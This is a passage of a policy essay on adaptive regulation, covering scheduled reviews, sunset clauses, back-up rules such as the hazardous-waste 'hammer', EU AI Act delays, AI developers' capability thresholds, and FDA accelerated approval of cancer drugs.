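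In one prominent dispute, a court stopped the government from dropping a survey requirement. The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 covers 24.4 million acres in Washington, Oregon and northern California. Its survey and monitoring rules apply to more than 400 species, and for some of those an agency must survey the population before it allows logging. In 2004 the George W. Bush administration tried to drop the survey requirement, partly because the plan had produced much less timber than promised. A district court overturned the change. It accepted that the government could change how it balanced its goals, but found that it had not properly analysed the consequences of giving up surveys that were justified in the original plan as a way of gaining information.

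Counts of lawsuits are limited evidence. Many disputes end without a ruling on the point at issue, as Ruhl and Fischman acknowledge, and four large programmes account for about half of the litigation they studied. The count also leaves out any agency that avoided adaptive management for fear of a lawsuit. A win in court shows only that a plan was legal, and Ruhl and Fischman say that courts may approve terrible applications of the method.

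### Why revising a rule takes as long as writing it

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how US federal agencies make rules, has no general shortcut for revising them. Anyone may petition an agency to amend a rule, and the agency must explain its decision if it refuses. If it agrees, it normally has to repeat the full rulemaking procedure.

Administrative law treats an agency's final decision as the end of debate, and a court then judges the agency on the record as it stood at the time. Adaptive management has no such endpoint, because the agency expects to keep making decisions. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, conclude that administrative law has to change.

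An agency can avoid some of the repetition by writing later adjustments into the original decision, stating what it will measure, which result will trigger a change and what the change may be. In 2005 a federal court in California held that the US Fish and Wildlife Service did not need a further impact statement to carry out an adaptive plan.

Glen Canyon Dam shows the difference between using a measure already in a plan and having to add one. The Bureau of Reclamation's 2016 plan allowed artificial floods, short releases that rebuild the river's sandbars, once enough sand had collected. The agency added cold-water releases against bass later. According to its *Glen Canyon Dam* page, it revised the plan's impact statement to address the threat from the fish. The first cold release came in July 2024, about two years after the bass began to spawn.

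But prior approval removes only the legal delay. In autumn 2025 there was enough sand for a flood, but the Bureau of Reclamation (2025) records that operational constraints and a government shutdown prevented it.

Emergency rules help with problems that officials did not foresee when they made the original decision. An interim final rule suits a harm that is growing while officials deliberate, because the agency issues the rule first and hears objections afterwards. A direct final rule is nearly useless for a disputed technology, because one objection can force the agency to return to the full procedure.

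An agency cannot fix a harmful statute by changing its own rules, however quickly it acts. Marchant and Stevens therefore want agencies to have a power of forbearance, which would let them decline to apply a statutory requirement that is backfiring. Suppose a law required every sprayer of an engineered microbe to use a particular disinfectant, and the disinfectant proved to help the microbe spread. An agency with forbearance could lift the requirement without waiting for the legislature. But it could also use the power to drop requirements that it, or the industry it regulates, simply dislikes. Requiring the agency to publish its evidence of backfiring, and setting an expiry date for each use of forbearance, would reduce that risk.

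Forbearance can only remove a duty, so a regulator that needs to impose a new one must still use emergency powers or ordinary rulemaking. Neither emergency rules nor forbearance produces information, so an agency with both could act quickly but would need monitoring to know when to act.

### Reviews on a timetable

A scheduled review removes an agency's choice about whether to re-examine a decision. President Carter ordered agencies to review their existing regulations in 1978, and Reagan, George H.W. Bush and Clinton launched their own versions. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, tried to find out what came of such efforts. They collected 32 federal initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, from a compilation by two government lawyers and from suggestions by officials and administrative lawyers.

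They first removed every initiative that had not affected the substance of a rule or that they could not confirm had taken place. This eliminated more than half, including six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. They then removed programmes that changed rules without gathering new evidence, and those that gathered evidence without changing rules. The federal highway safety agency, for instance, actively studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used a study to adjust a rule.

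Five of the 32 remained: the air quality standards, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Because the search was informal, a few more may exist. But the initiatives came from people who knew the field, so initiatives like these five are probably rare.

Agencies resist reviews, McCray and colleagues suggest, because officials find it harder to enforce a rule that may soon change, don't want to appear to flip-flop, and have little money to spare for old rules. More surprisingly, outside groups on both sides do not press for reviews either. Firms may prefer a bad rule they can plan around to a better one that keeps changing, and public-interest groups may fear fighting the same battle repeatedly against richer opponents. In the air, drug and aviation cases, the push for revision came from outside the agency.

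The air quality standards are the fullest example of periodic review. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, adding the requirement at the last minute while reconciling two versions of a bill. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the limit. The EPA has repeatedly missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and won court orders.

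The reviews still changed the rules, sometimes tightening a limit and sometimes relaxing it. Between 1980 and 2009 the EPA adjusted its standard for airborne particles three times. It began with a limit on all suspended particles, moved to those under 10 micrometres as studies linked smaller particles to illness, and later added a limit for those under 2.5 micrometres. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. The review timetable probably increased the supply of evidence, because researchers and funders have less reason to study a question that an agency has closed for good.

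McCray and colleagues think that reviews less often than every five years might have been enough. The deadline was useful mainly because it gave outsiders grounds to sue. Marchant and Cary Coglianese pointed to another fault in the system in 2004, arguing that the EPA exaggerated the role of science to avoid giving reasons for its value judgments.

### California's electric vehicle mandate

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2 percent of each large manufacturer's sales in the state by 1998 and 10 percent by 2003. The board knew that these targets might prove unrealistic and committed itself to reviewing the programme every two years. It eventually relaxed the requirement. Marchant and Stevens count this as a success that made the programme "more feasible and resilient".

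The board would have relaxed the target whether it had learned that batteries were improving too slowly or had given in to lobbying by the car industry, so the relaxation by itself is poor evidence for either explanation. McCray and colleagues' distinction helps here, because the review clearly changed the rule, but it is unclear whether the board learned anything first.

This is harder to answer than it is for the air quality reviews, where outside scientists check the EPA's evidence and the agency has both tightened and loosened its limits. In California the evidence was about whether manufacturers could build and sell enough electric cars, which depended partly on how hard they tried. That information comes only from the firms' own efforts, and the prospect of a relaxed target weakens those efforts. A company that expects a review in two years may invest little and then report that the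 target is out of reach.

Better evidence would include independent estimates of battery costs, the progress of small firms with no older product to protect, and whether the board tightened the target again when the technology improved. Without it, one can say at most that the review let the board relax the mandate when it might otherwise have abandoned it. To discourage waiting, a legislature could let firms that meet the original target sell credits to those that don't, so that the firms that met it would lose money if the rule were relaxed.

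Marchant and Stevens also suggest that regular reviews would make agencies less inclined to regulate too early, since they would know they could act later. The opposite seems at least as likely, because an agency that can correct a mistake in two years risks less by acting now.

### Compulsory plans and overlapping regulators

A duty to plan requires other organisations to prepare for change without altering the regulator's own rules. The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act of 2008 lets the government require bodies that provide public services to report how they assess and act on climate risks. Joyce Coffee, writing for the business site TriplePundit, notes that early evaluations called the power a catalyst for many organisations. This is evidence that the duty prompted organisations to act, but it is weak evidence of how well they would cope with a flood.

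Marchant and Stevens also recommend having several semi-independent bodies oversee a technology, so that one can act if another is slow. Aviation offers some support for this idea. After cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners in 1974, critics accused the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, of resisting the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations. The board investigates crashes, and in 1975 Congress made it fully independent. McCray and colleagues, citing a congressional report, write that the board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport and that the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80 percent.

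The board cannot change a rule itself, so it has no past decisions to defend when it looks for the cause of a crash. McCray and colleagues' five surviving programmes all separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide. This separation may matter more than overlap between regulators, and having several regulators would add little if they all relied on the manufacturer's data.

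### Revision mechanisms in AI rules

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, recommend adaptive management for AI and looked for it in four prominent frameworks. All four had some way of changing:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 a "living document" and promises regular reviews with public input.
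- China labelled its August 2023 rules for generative AI services "interim", and Kolt and colleagues expected a general AI law to replace them.
- The US executive order of October 2023 left much to the discretion of agencies, and a president could amend or revoke it at any time.
- The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is hard to amend as a whole, but it allows changes to certain key provisions, and technical standards and a code of practice fill in much of the detail. Postponing its application dates, by contrast, takes a new law.

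The clearest use of any of these mechanisms has been President Trump's revocation of the executive order in January 2025, on his first day back in office and 15 months after President Biden signed it. The revocation resulted from a change of president, without a prior review of how the order was working, so in McCray and colleagues' terms it was changing without learning. Kolt and colleagues report that a draft of China's replacement law first circulated in March 2024.

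Kolt and colleagues also found that none of the frameworks specifies what information should lead to a change. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would need to learn before adding a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems or removing one. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because nobody can list every contingency in advance, and narrow triggers might fail to cover a new danger.

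Older regulatory programmes suggest a way to govern a fast-moving technology without fixing in advance what should trigger new rules. Congress required the EPA to review its limits on particles every five years, with an outside committee judging the evidence and the courts enforcing the deadline. It did not specify what level of illness should lead to a new limit. An AI framework could work the same way, without predicting what the next model will be able to do. Five years would be far too long for AI, however, because the systems under review may have been replaced several times by then.

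## Sunset clauses and back-up rules: what legislatures tried

An agency can complete every scheduled review on time and still leave the rule unchanged. Sunset clauses and back-up rules go further because they attach a legal consequence to inaction. A sunset clause ends a rule, so the rule's opponents can wait for it to expire, while a back-up rule brings in a stricter one, so its opponents have to act before it takes effect.

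### How a sunset clause moves the burden of inertia

Passing or repealing a federal law in the United States normally takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, so blocking a change is much easier than making one. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) explains that a temporary law and a permanent one can differ only in what happens if Congress does nothing. Opponents of a permanent law must find the votes to repeal it, while supporters of a temporary law must find the votes to pass it again. The First Congress debated this when it considered a tax on imports. Some members thought an end date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal, and Congress included an end date.

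Gersen argues that a temporary law can take more or less total effort than a permanent one, even though legislators must vote again to renew it. A temporary law is easier to pass in the first place. Supporters also spend effort defending a law between votes, and a three-year law needs little defending because its opponents can wait for it to expire. Gersen thinks that very short laws probably take more effort overall to pass and renew.

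The main benefit of a sunset clause is that a second vote lets legislators use what they have learned since the first one, which matters most when the original decision was likely to be wrong. The delay also gives panic time to fade, and Gersen recommends temporary laws in particular for newly recognised risks, which the public often overestimates. Lobbyists have more reason to be honest too, because they will need the same legislators again in a few years. But legislators may examine a temporary law less carefully, and if the first decision was right, the second vote mainly gives opponents a chance to end a good rule.

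The gain from a sunset clause, like the option value in Arrow and Fisher's model, depends on new facts arriving, and the clause itself doesn't produce any. *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (Ranchordás, 2015) therefore recommends pairing temporary rules with systematic tests and reviews when regulators cannot predict how a new product will behave. Ranchordás's short companion essay, *The Innovation State*, argues that objective evaluation makes such experiments worthwhile even though "the real world is not a lab". Ranchordás also proposes "sunrise clauses", which set rules for a developing technology now but bring them into force later, so that firms have time to adjust.

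### The American states after 1976

Colorado passed the first modern sunset law in 1976, and by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*, 36 states had some version of one. The laws were part of a movement against growing bureaucracy whose leaders included Common Cause, a citizens' lobby. They mostly cover government agencies and licensing boards, so they are indirect evidence about rules for a technology.

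Texas has one of the best-known sunset review systems. Its Sunset Advisory Commission holds public hearings on an agency and advises the legislature to continue, reform or abolish it. If the legislature does nothing, the agency closes. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), the commission reviewed 13 bodies in the 2024–2025 cycle, in fields such as criminal justice and information technology, and the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations.

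Few sunset reviews end a board or law. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) covers 505 reviews from 11 states, most conducted between 2005 and 2014. The states let 104 of the boards or laws (21 percent) lapse, but 79 of those were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to about 11 percent. Texas closed 14 of the 79 it reviewed. Many of the bodies that survived changed in some way. Maryland, for example, abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, and moved the work to a committee under its nursing board.

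Florida's regulation of trucking is one of the more impressive cases. Since 1929 the state had controlled which trucking firms could enter the market and what they could charge. In 1980 the law expired after an intensive review, despite vigorous lobbying by the Florida Trucking Association, according to a document in the Alaska Legislature's committee files. If the law had been permanent, the association would only have had to block a repeal. Congress loosened federal trucking rules the same year, so the political mood probably helped too.

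Baugus and Bose report that Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, South Carolina and Wyoming had repealed their sunset laws by 2010. Florida followed in 2011. Gersen attributes the loss of enthusiasm to the burden of preparing for and conducting reviews whose benefits seemed small or uncertain. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in 1982 that the laws had abolished only trivial regulations that would probably have gone anyway. A Common Cause survey in the Alaska Legislature's files was more positive. More than half of the states with sunset laws said legislators had gained useful experience overseeing agencies, and Common Cause attributed some of the disappointment to states expecting instant savings.

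### Spending and growth with and without sunset laws

In a review of what other states had saved, Nevada's legislature estimated that Texas gained $783.7 million from sunset reviews over the 27 years to 2009 and spent $28.6 million on them, a return of 27 to 1. The gain averaged about $29 million a year, which is little for a state the size of Texas. The estimate also relies on forecasts of what each change would save, and nobody can observe what Texas would have spent without the reviews.

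Comparing states avoids that problem but creates others. Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, used data on state spending and employment. In the simplest comparison, states with sunset laws spent slightly less than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Waller still concludes that the laws reduce spending and improve services, and that they do so through closer oversight of officials, not by closing agencies. The effect was strongest in states that review every agency. This fits the Common Cause survey, but states that chose to review everything may already have been more intent on saving money.

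Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make a much larger claim in a 2025 article covering the states from 1963 to 2022. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how adopting states changed after their laws with how other states changed over the same years. Adopting a sunset law is associated with a 27 percent rise in real output per person within ten years, or about $9,000, according to Quandt's summary of the results in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. The gains taper off after about five years, which Quandt and Jones attribute to early reviews clearing a backlog of useless agencies.

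An increase of 27 percent over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, more than doubling an American state's usual growth rate. It is very hard to see how closing one board in nine could do that. The method assumes that adopting and non-adopting states would otherwise have grown alike, but many states adopted their laws between 1976 and 1982, when an energy boom was raising growth in Texas, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alaska. Quandt reports that the average effect is meaningfully smaller without the poorly matched states, and that some groups of adopters show no gain or a loss. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that campaigns for changes of this kind in state government.

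The same project separately studied sunset clauses on regulations, which are closer to what Marchant and Stevens have in mind. Since 1991, Tennessee's administrative rules have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the state's output per person ended up roughly $3,000 higher than that of a "synthetic" Tennessee, a weighted mixture of other states. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive. One state's economy can do well for decades for many reasons, so this is a weak basis for copying Tennessee.

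The narrower claim that sunset clauses reduce the amount of regulation has better support. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared review procedures in all fifty states and found that sunset provisions were the most effective at reducing regulation. But these reductions may have removed useful rules as well as obsolete ones.

### Renewal until permanent: the Internet Tax Freedom Act

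In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years. Legislators wanted to see how the young internet developed before states began to tax it. Congress extended the ban in 2001, 2004 and 2007, and then several times for shorter periods, before making it permanent in February 2016. By then internet access was a mature industry with little need for the protection.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers an explanation that fits this history. In its model, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators could accept the permanent policy that would return if the temporary one lapsed, not on the temporary policy itself. Had the Internet Tax Freedom Act lapsed, states could have taxed every household's internet connection, and few members of Congress wanted to be blamed for that. If the model is right, the result would have been much the same whether the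 ban was working well or badly.

The most common complaint about sunset clauses is that legislatures renew laws routinely. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011) argues that sunset clauses don't tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. A study quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group, found that Idaho's legislature "more or less automatically extended" the state's rules, and that the annual expiry may have encouraged agencies to issue temporary rules to avoid review. In 2019 Idaho had the opposite problem when the two chambers quarrelled and went home without passing the usual renewal, so the state's whole body of regulations was about to lapse. The governor reissued most of it under emergency powers and used the chance to drop many rules, a reduction that may have been sensible but that nobody had planned.

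Expiry has sometimes worked as intended. The Patriot Act gave US security agencies wider surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and several of those powers had end dates. Congress renewed most of them in 2006, but changed the law in 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed how much telephone data the government was collecting. *It's Time We Gave Every Law a Time Limit*, in *National Review*, credits the expiry date, because Congress could not simply ignore the public's reaction. Congress had new information when it voted again on surveillance, whereas no comparable discovery came between the votes on internet taxes.

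Expiry dates also attract lobbying, as Gersen's arithmetic shows. Suppose a law is worth 1 a year to a company, and the company values each future year at 0.9 of the year before. A permanent law is then worth 10 to the company and a five-year law about 4.1. The company should pay less for the five-year law, but it has to pay again at each renewal. If renewal were certain, the successive five-year laws would together be worth the same 10. Legislators may still prefer them to a permanent law, because the company has reason to keep contributing before each expiry. Opponents also get a regular occasion to mobilise, which Alexander Hamilton considered an advantage when he defended the constitutional two-year limit on army funding.

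Investors may find temporary rules harder to plan around. A firm considering a plant that takes eight years to pay for itself will discount a favourable rule that lasts five. Kysar's criticisms draw heavily on tax law, where this problem is serious. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that the case against temporary laws is compelling for taxes but too broad as a general rule. For a new technology, a permanent rule written before the technology is well understood may be no easier to plan around, since investors expect the legislature to change it eventually.

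For safety, the most important choice is which rule expires. If a safety requirement expires, the product is left unregulated, so a company that dislikes the requirement gets its way whenever the legislature deadlocks. If an exemption or a trial permit expires, the ordinary rules apply again, and the company has to justify a renewal. For a technology that could cause serious harm, a legislature would usually do better to put sunset clauses on exemptions and permits than on safety requirements.

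### Back-up rules: clean air, hazardous waste and cars

A back-up rule sets out in advance what happens if the first rule fails. The US Clean Air Act contains the standard example. Pollution monitors measure whether each region meets the national limits. If a region doesn't, the state has to adopt a stricter plan. A company that wants to build a large new source of pollution there must install the tightest controls available and pay for reductions elsewhere that more than cancel its own emissions.

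For ozone, the main ingredient of smog, amendments in 1990 created five classes of region, from "marginal" to "extreme". A region that misses its deadline automatically moves up a class and faces stricter requirements. In a "moderate" area, a new plant must arrange cuts of 1.15 tons for each ton it adds, and in an "extreme" area, 1.5 tons. Congress set these consequences years in advance, when no particular city was arguing for leniency.

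The ladder is not fully automatic, because the EPA first has to find that the region missed the deadline. St Louis had until November 1996 to meet the ozone standard, and the EPA then had six months to determine whether it had. The agency made the finding in 2001, after the Sierra Club, an environmental group, obtained a court order. The EPA then gave the region more time, but a federal appeals court struck down the extension in 2002. The back-up rule gave campaigners something definite to sue over, but it took them more than five years to get the rule's consequences applied.

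In 1984 Congress took a blunter approach to hazardous waste. Many members distrusted the EPA, whose previous head had resigned the year before amid a scandal over toxic waste clean-up. Congress ordered the agency to write standards for treating waste before burial, in batches with fixed deadlines. Under a provision lawyers called a "hammer", burying any listed waste that still had no standard on May 8, 1990 would become illegal.

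Companies usually gain when a regulator is slow, but the hammer gave industry a reason to want the rule finished. Delay would have brought a ban stricter than almost any standard the EPA was likely to write. The EPA issued the last batch of standards on May 8, 1990, the day of the deadline.

Earlier batches had a "soft hammer". If the EPA missed those dates, companies could keep burying waste in better-built landfills, provided they certified that no practical treatment existed. The EPA left some wastes in those batches without standards until 1990. This suggests that a harsher consequence led the agency to finish more of its standards on time, though the agency had also gained experience by then, which may explain some of the difference. The EPA also repeatedly missed its five-yearly reviews of air quality limits, where a missed review had no automatic consequence.

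A consequence can also be too harsh to be believable. If a ban on burial had left factories with nowhere to send their waste, Congress would probably have repealed it. The 1984 law reduced that risk by letting the EPA postpone a ban for up to two years where treatment capacity was too low.

The National Low Emission Vehicle programme, which began in the late 1990s, shows how a back-up rule can support a voluntary agreement. Carmakers agreed to sell cars cleaner than federal law required, and in return participating states in the north-east agreed not to impose their own standards. If either side broke its commitments, an "off-ramp" let the other leave. States could then lawfully adopt California's stricter standards, as New York and Massachusetts already had, and carmakers would have had to build different cars for different states, which they wanted to avoid. Tighter federal standards began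 to replace the programme, starting with the 2004 models.

| | Trigger | What follows | Who could stall it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, ozone | A region misses its deadline | Tougher duties for the state and for new plants | The EPA, by not making the finding |
| Hazardous waste, 1984 | The EPA sets no standard by May 8, 1990 | A ban on burying the waste | Congress, by changing the law |
| Low-emission vehicles | Either side breaks the agreement | The other side may leave it | Nobody, once a party decided to leave |

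Marchant and Stevens add that several studies of voluntary programmes found such a "regulatory stick" to be a key factor in success. They also concede that the main weakness of back-up rules is that people usually can't foresee how a new technology will cause trouble. Congress, by contrast, knew which pollutants and wastes it was worried about. A back-up rule for the soil bacterium imagined earlier might cover survival beyond the intended season but miss the transfer of a gene to a weed. A trigger based on any kind of harm, such as a number of confirmed injuries, would cover more surprises but take effect later.

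### Expiry and delay in AI laws

Utah put an end date on one of the first American state laws about generative AI. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which required businesses to disclose when customers were dealing with AI, was due to expire in May 2025. The legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty in a companion law, though one year was little time to learn how the duty had worked.

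The European Union's AI Act has a much gentler form of sunset clause. It gives the European Commission the power to amend parts of the Act, including the list of high-risk uses, for five years. The power then renews for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. Under an ordinary sunset clause, it would lapse unless its supporters acted to extend it. The Act also requires the Commission to review the list every year, but nothing expires if the Commission fails to do so.

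The Act's start dates work like the sunrise clauses that Ranchordás recommends. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps set insurance prices, were to apply from August 2, 2026, two years after the Act came into force. The technical standards meant to set out how companies could comply were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties only after confirming that standards and guidance were available, and no later than fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president responsible, denied that the EU was backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, which also cited reports of lobbying by American and European technology companies.

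Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the dates. The Council gave final approval on June 29, 2026, five weeks before the old deadline. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. While delaying these duties, the same law banned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and gave companies less extra time to mark AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed.

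Joerg Heidrich, a German IT lawyer, called the delay inevitable because the August 2026 date was practically impossible to meet (The Decoder, *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*). Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk duties excessive, objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gave itself more time. Both may be right. The threat to enforce the old date was not credible, because enforcing the duties without standards would have hurt companies and overstretched regulators, and both could ask the legislature for relief. In the hazardous waste case a missed deadline hurt companies too, but the easiest way to avoid the ban was for the EPA to finish its work, whereas in Europe it was easier to move the date.

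Fixed dates are simpler to plan around than a condition that the Commission would judge for itself. But nothing in the new timetable penalises anyone if the standards are late again, so a second postponement is quite possible. As a back-up rule, the EU could publish simple default requirements now that would apply on the start date to any field still without an agreed standard. Companies would then have a reason to help finish the standards, if the defaults were a little stricter than the standards.

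In 2025, Republicans in the US Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the plan, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 cannot by itself override state laws, according to the legal news service Mondaq. Like the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the ban would have temporarily barred states from acting in a young industry. Congress later made that act permanent, and the AI ban could easily have become permanent too, especially since letting it lapse would have brought back dozens of state laws at once.

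### Capability thresholds as private back-up rules

Some AI developers have written back-up rules for themselves. They promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. This suits a technology whose abilities are hard to forecast, because nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold. Anthropic first acted on such a threshold in May 2025, when it applied stricter security and usage controls to its Claude Opus 4 model. It could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had not established this. In the same month it narrowed the security standard, so that the controls no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

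On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. Anthropic based its judgement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

Counting expectations makes the trigger go off earlier, which is useful when safeguards take months to build, but it also makes the trigger harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could see whether the EPA had issued a standard by May 8, 1990, but only people with access to Anthropic's internal data can judge how fast its research is going. METR, an independent evaluator that had such access, estimated that month that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March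 2024 and October 2025. METR also thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. However, a false statement in a securities filing can bring legal liability, so the announcement is more credible than a similar sentence in a blog post.

The weaker part is what happens once the threshold is reached. Congress wrote the ban on burying waste, and neither the EPA nor the waste companies could relax it. Anthropic, by contrast, decides when it has reached its threshold, chooses the safeguards and can amend the policy, which it has done several times since 2023. It also has competitors, and a developer that expects others to go ahead regardless has a reason to choose safeguards that cause little delay.

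California has closed part of this gap. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, and a company that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. A company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A legislature that wanted something closer to the 1984 hammer could let an outside evaluator decide when a model has crossed a threshold. The law itself could set minimum safeguards that apply from that day unless the developer has already adopted stronger ones.

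## Conditional approval, monitoring and recall: studies of drugs, devices and vehicles

Drug regulators were attaching conditions to risky products long before AI developers did. They let some medicines onto the market on incomplete evidence, provided the manufacturer finishes testing them, and they can withdraw the ones that fail. Marchant and Stevens call this adaptive product approval. It depends on the manufacturer completing the trial, somebody noticing the side effects, the regulator acting, and people no longer using the product. If each step independently had an 80 percent chance of working, all four would work only 41 percent of the time.

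### Approving a drug on a surrogate endpoint

A company seeking ordinary approval in the United States must show that its drug helps patients, for example by lengthening their lives. Showing this can take many years when the disease progresses slowly. In 1992, after pressure from patients, the FDA created a faster route called accelerated approval. The company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as a laboratory result or a scan, that is "reasonably likely to predict" a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether the drug provides that benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one.

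Most of these drugs treat cancer, and the usual surrogate is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) explains that doctors can see an effect on tumour growth quickly, whereas showing that patients live longer requires longer and sometimes larger trials. But a drug can shrink tumours without extending anyone's life, because the cancer returns or the treatment itself causes harm. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) notes that the surrogates used for cancer drugs have only a weak to moderate association with survival or quality of life.

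The early trials are also small. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The trials behind the original approvals had a median of 143 patients, and 70 of the 102 had no comparison group.

### How many approvals the later trials confirmed

The most quoted count comes from Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff's *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (JAMA, 2024). They identified 129 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug separately, and looked closely at the 46 that were more than five years old. The table compares their results with those of the two other studies, which covered different years.

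| Study | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46, from 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, from 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90, from 2012–2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% |

The three groups overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, about three in five approvals become regular and about one in five is withdrawn. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* (Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar withdrawal rate, 15 of 66 approvals since 2009.

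The FDA sometimes converts an approval to regular without evidence that patients live longer or feel better. Of the 46 approvals that Liu and colleagues followed, 20 had shown either benefit in a confirmatory trial, 19 had not and 7 had no results yet. The FDA converted 29 of the 46, so at least nine became regular without such evidence. Of all 48 conversions in the study, 19 rested on longer survival. Another 21 rested on progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies, and seven on tumour response, so companies often confirmed one surrogate with another. The remaining conversion went through despite a negative trial.

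Confirmatory trials also tend to study different patients. In 30 of the 48 cases, the regular approval covered a different use from the original one, often an earlier stage of treatment. That can bring a good drug to more people, but it may remain unclear whether the drug helps the patients who received it first. Edward Cliff, one of the three researchers, said in the American Association for Cancer Research article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that once the FDA has converted an approval, it loses much of its leverage, which makes it harder to get further trials finished or to remove the drug.

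Longer survival is a hard test to meet, however. In slower cancers, patients often go on to other treatments, which makes survival harder to compare. Cliff recommends collecting good quality-of-life data for these cancers. Some drugs that failed to show a survival benefit may still have been worth taking.

Conversion and withdrawal are both slow. Tibau and colleagues found a median time of 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, with data to August 2025, covers only drugs approved without a comparison group. The 23 American withdrawals in that category took five years on average, and the slowest took ten. Of 67 such American approvals still awaiting confirmation, 18 had passed the deadline for their trials, compared with 4 of 78 in China.

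Liu and colleagues report that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. Part of that fall reflects short follow-up, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to withdraw by 2024, when the study was published. The time to conversion rose over the same period, from 1.6 years to 3.6, and short follow-up cannot explain the rise because it would make the time look shorter.

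Slow conversion to regular approval is a warning sign. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, drugs shown to extend survival received regular approval in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the others. Whether the company had already started its confirmatory trial made an even bigger difference, with conversion taking 2.8 years if it had and 5.6 if it had not.

### What Congress changed in 2022

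In December 2022 Congress acted on that difference. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or to start by a set date. By the day of approval the agency must specify the conditions of the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and the FDA must publish what they report. It can start expedited withdrawal if the company delays the trial, if the trial fails, if other evidence shows the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or if the company advertises it misleadingly.

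According to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025), the reforms gave the agency's authority new "teeth". They rely mainly on the FDA's bargaining power before approval. The evidence for the reform is weaker than the gap between 2.8 and 5.6 years suggests. A company with a promising drug is more likely to have paid for a large trial early, so part of the gap probably reflects the drug and not the timing of the trial. Also, 81 of the 102 converted approvals already had a trial running, so the new power could have sped up only about a fifth of them. Starting a trial earlier also doesn't determine what it measures.

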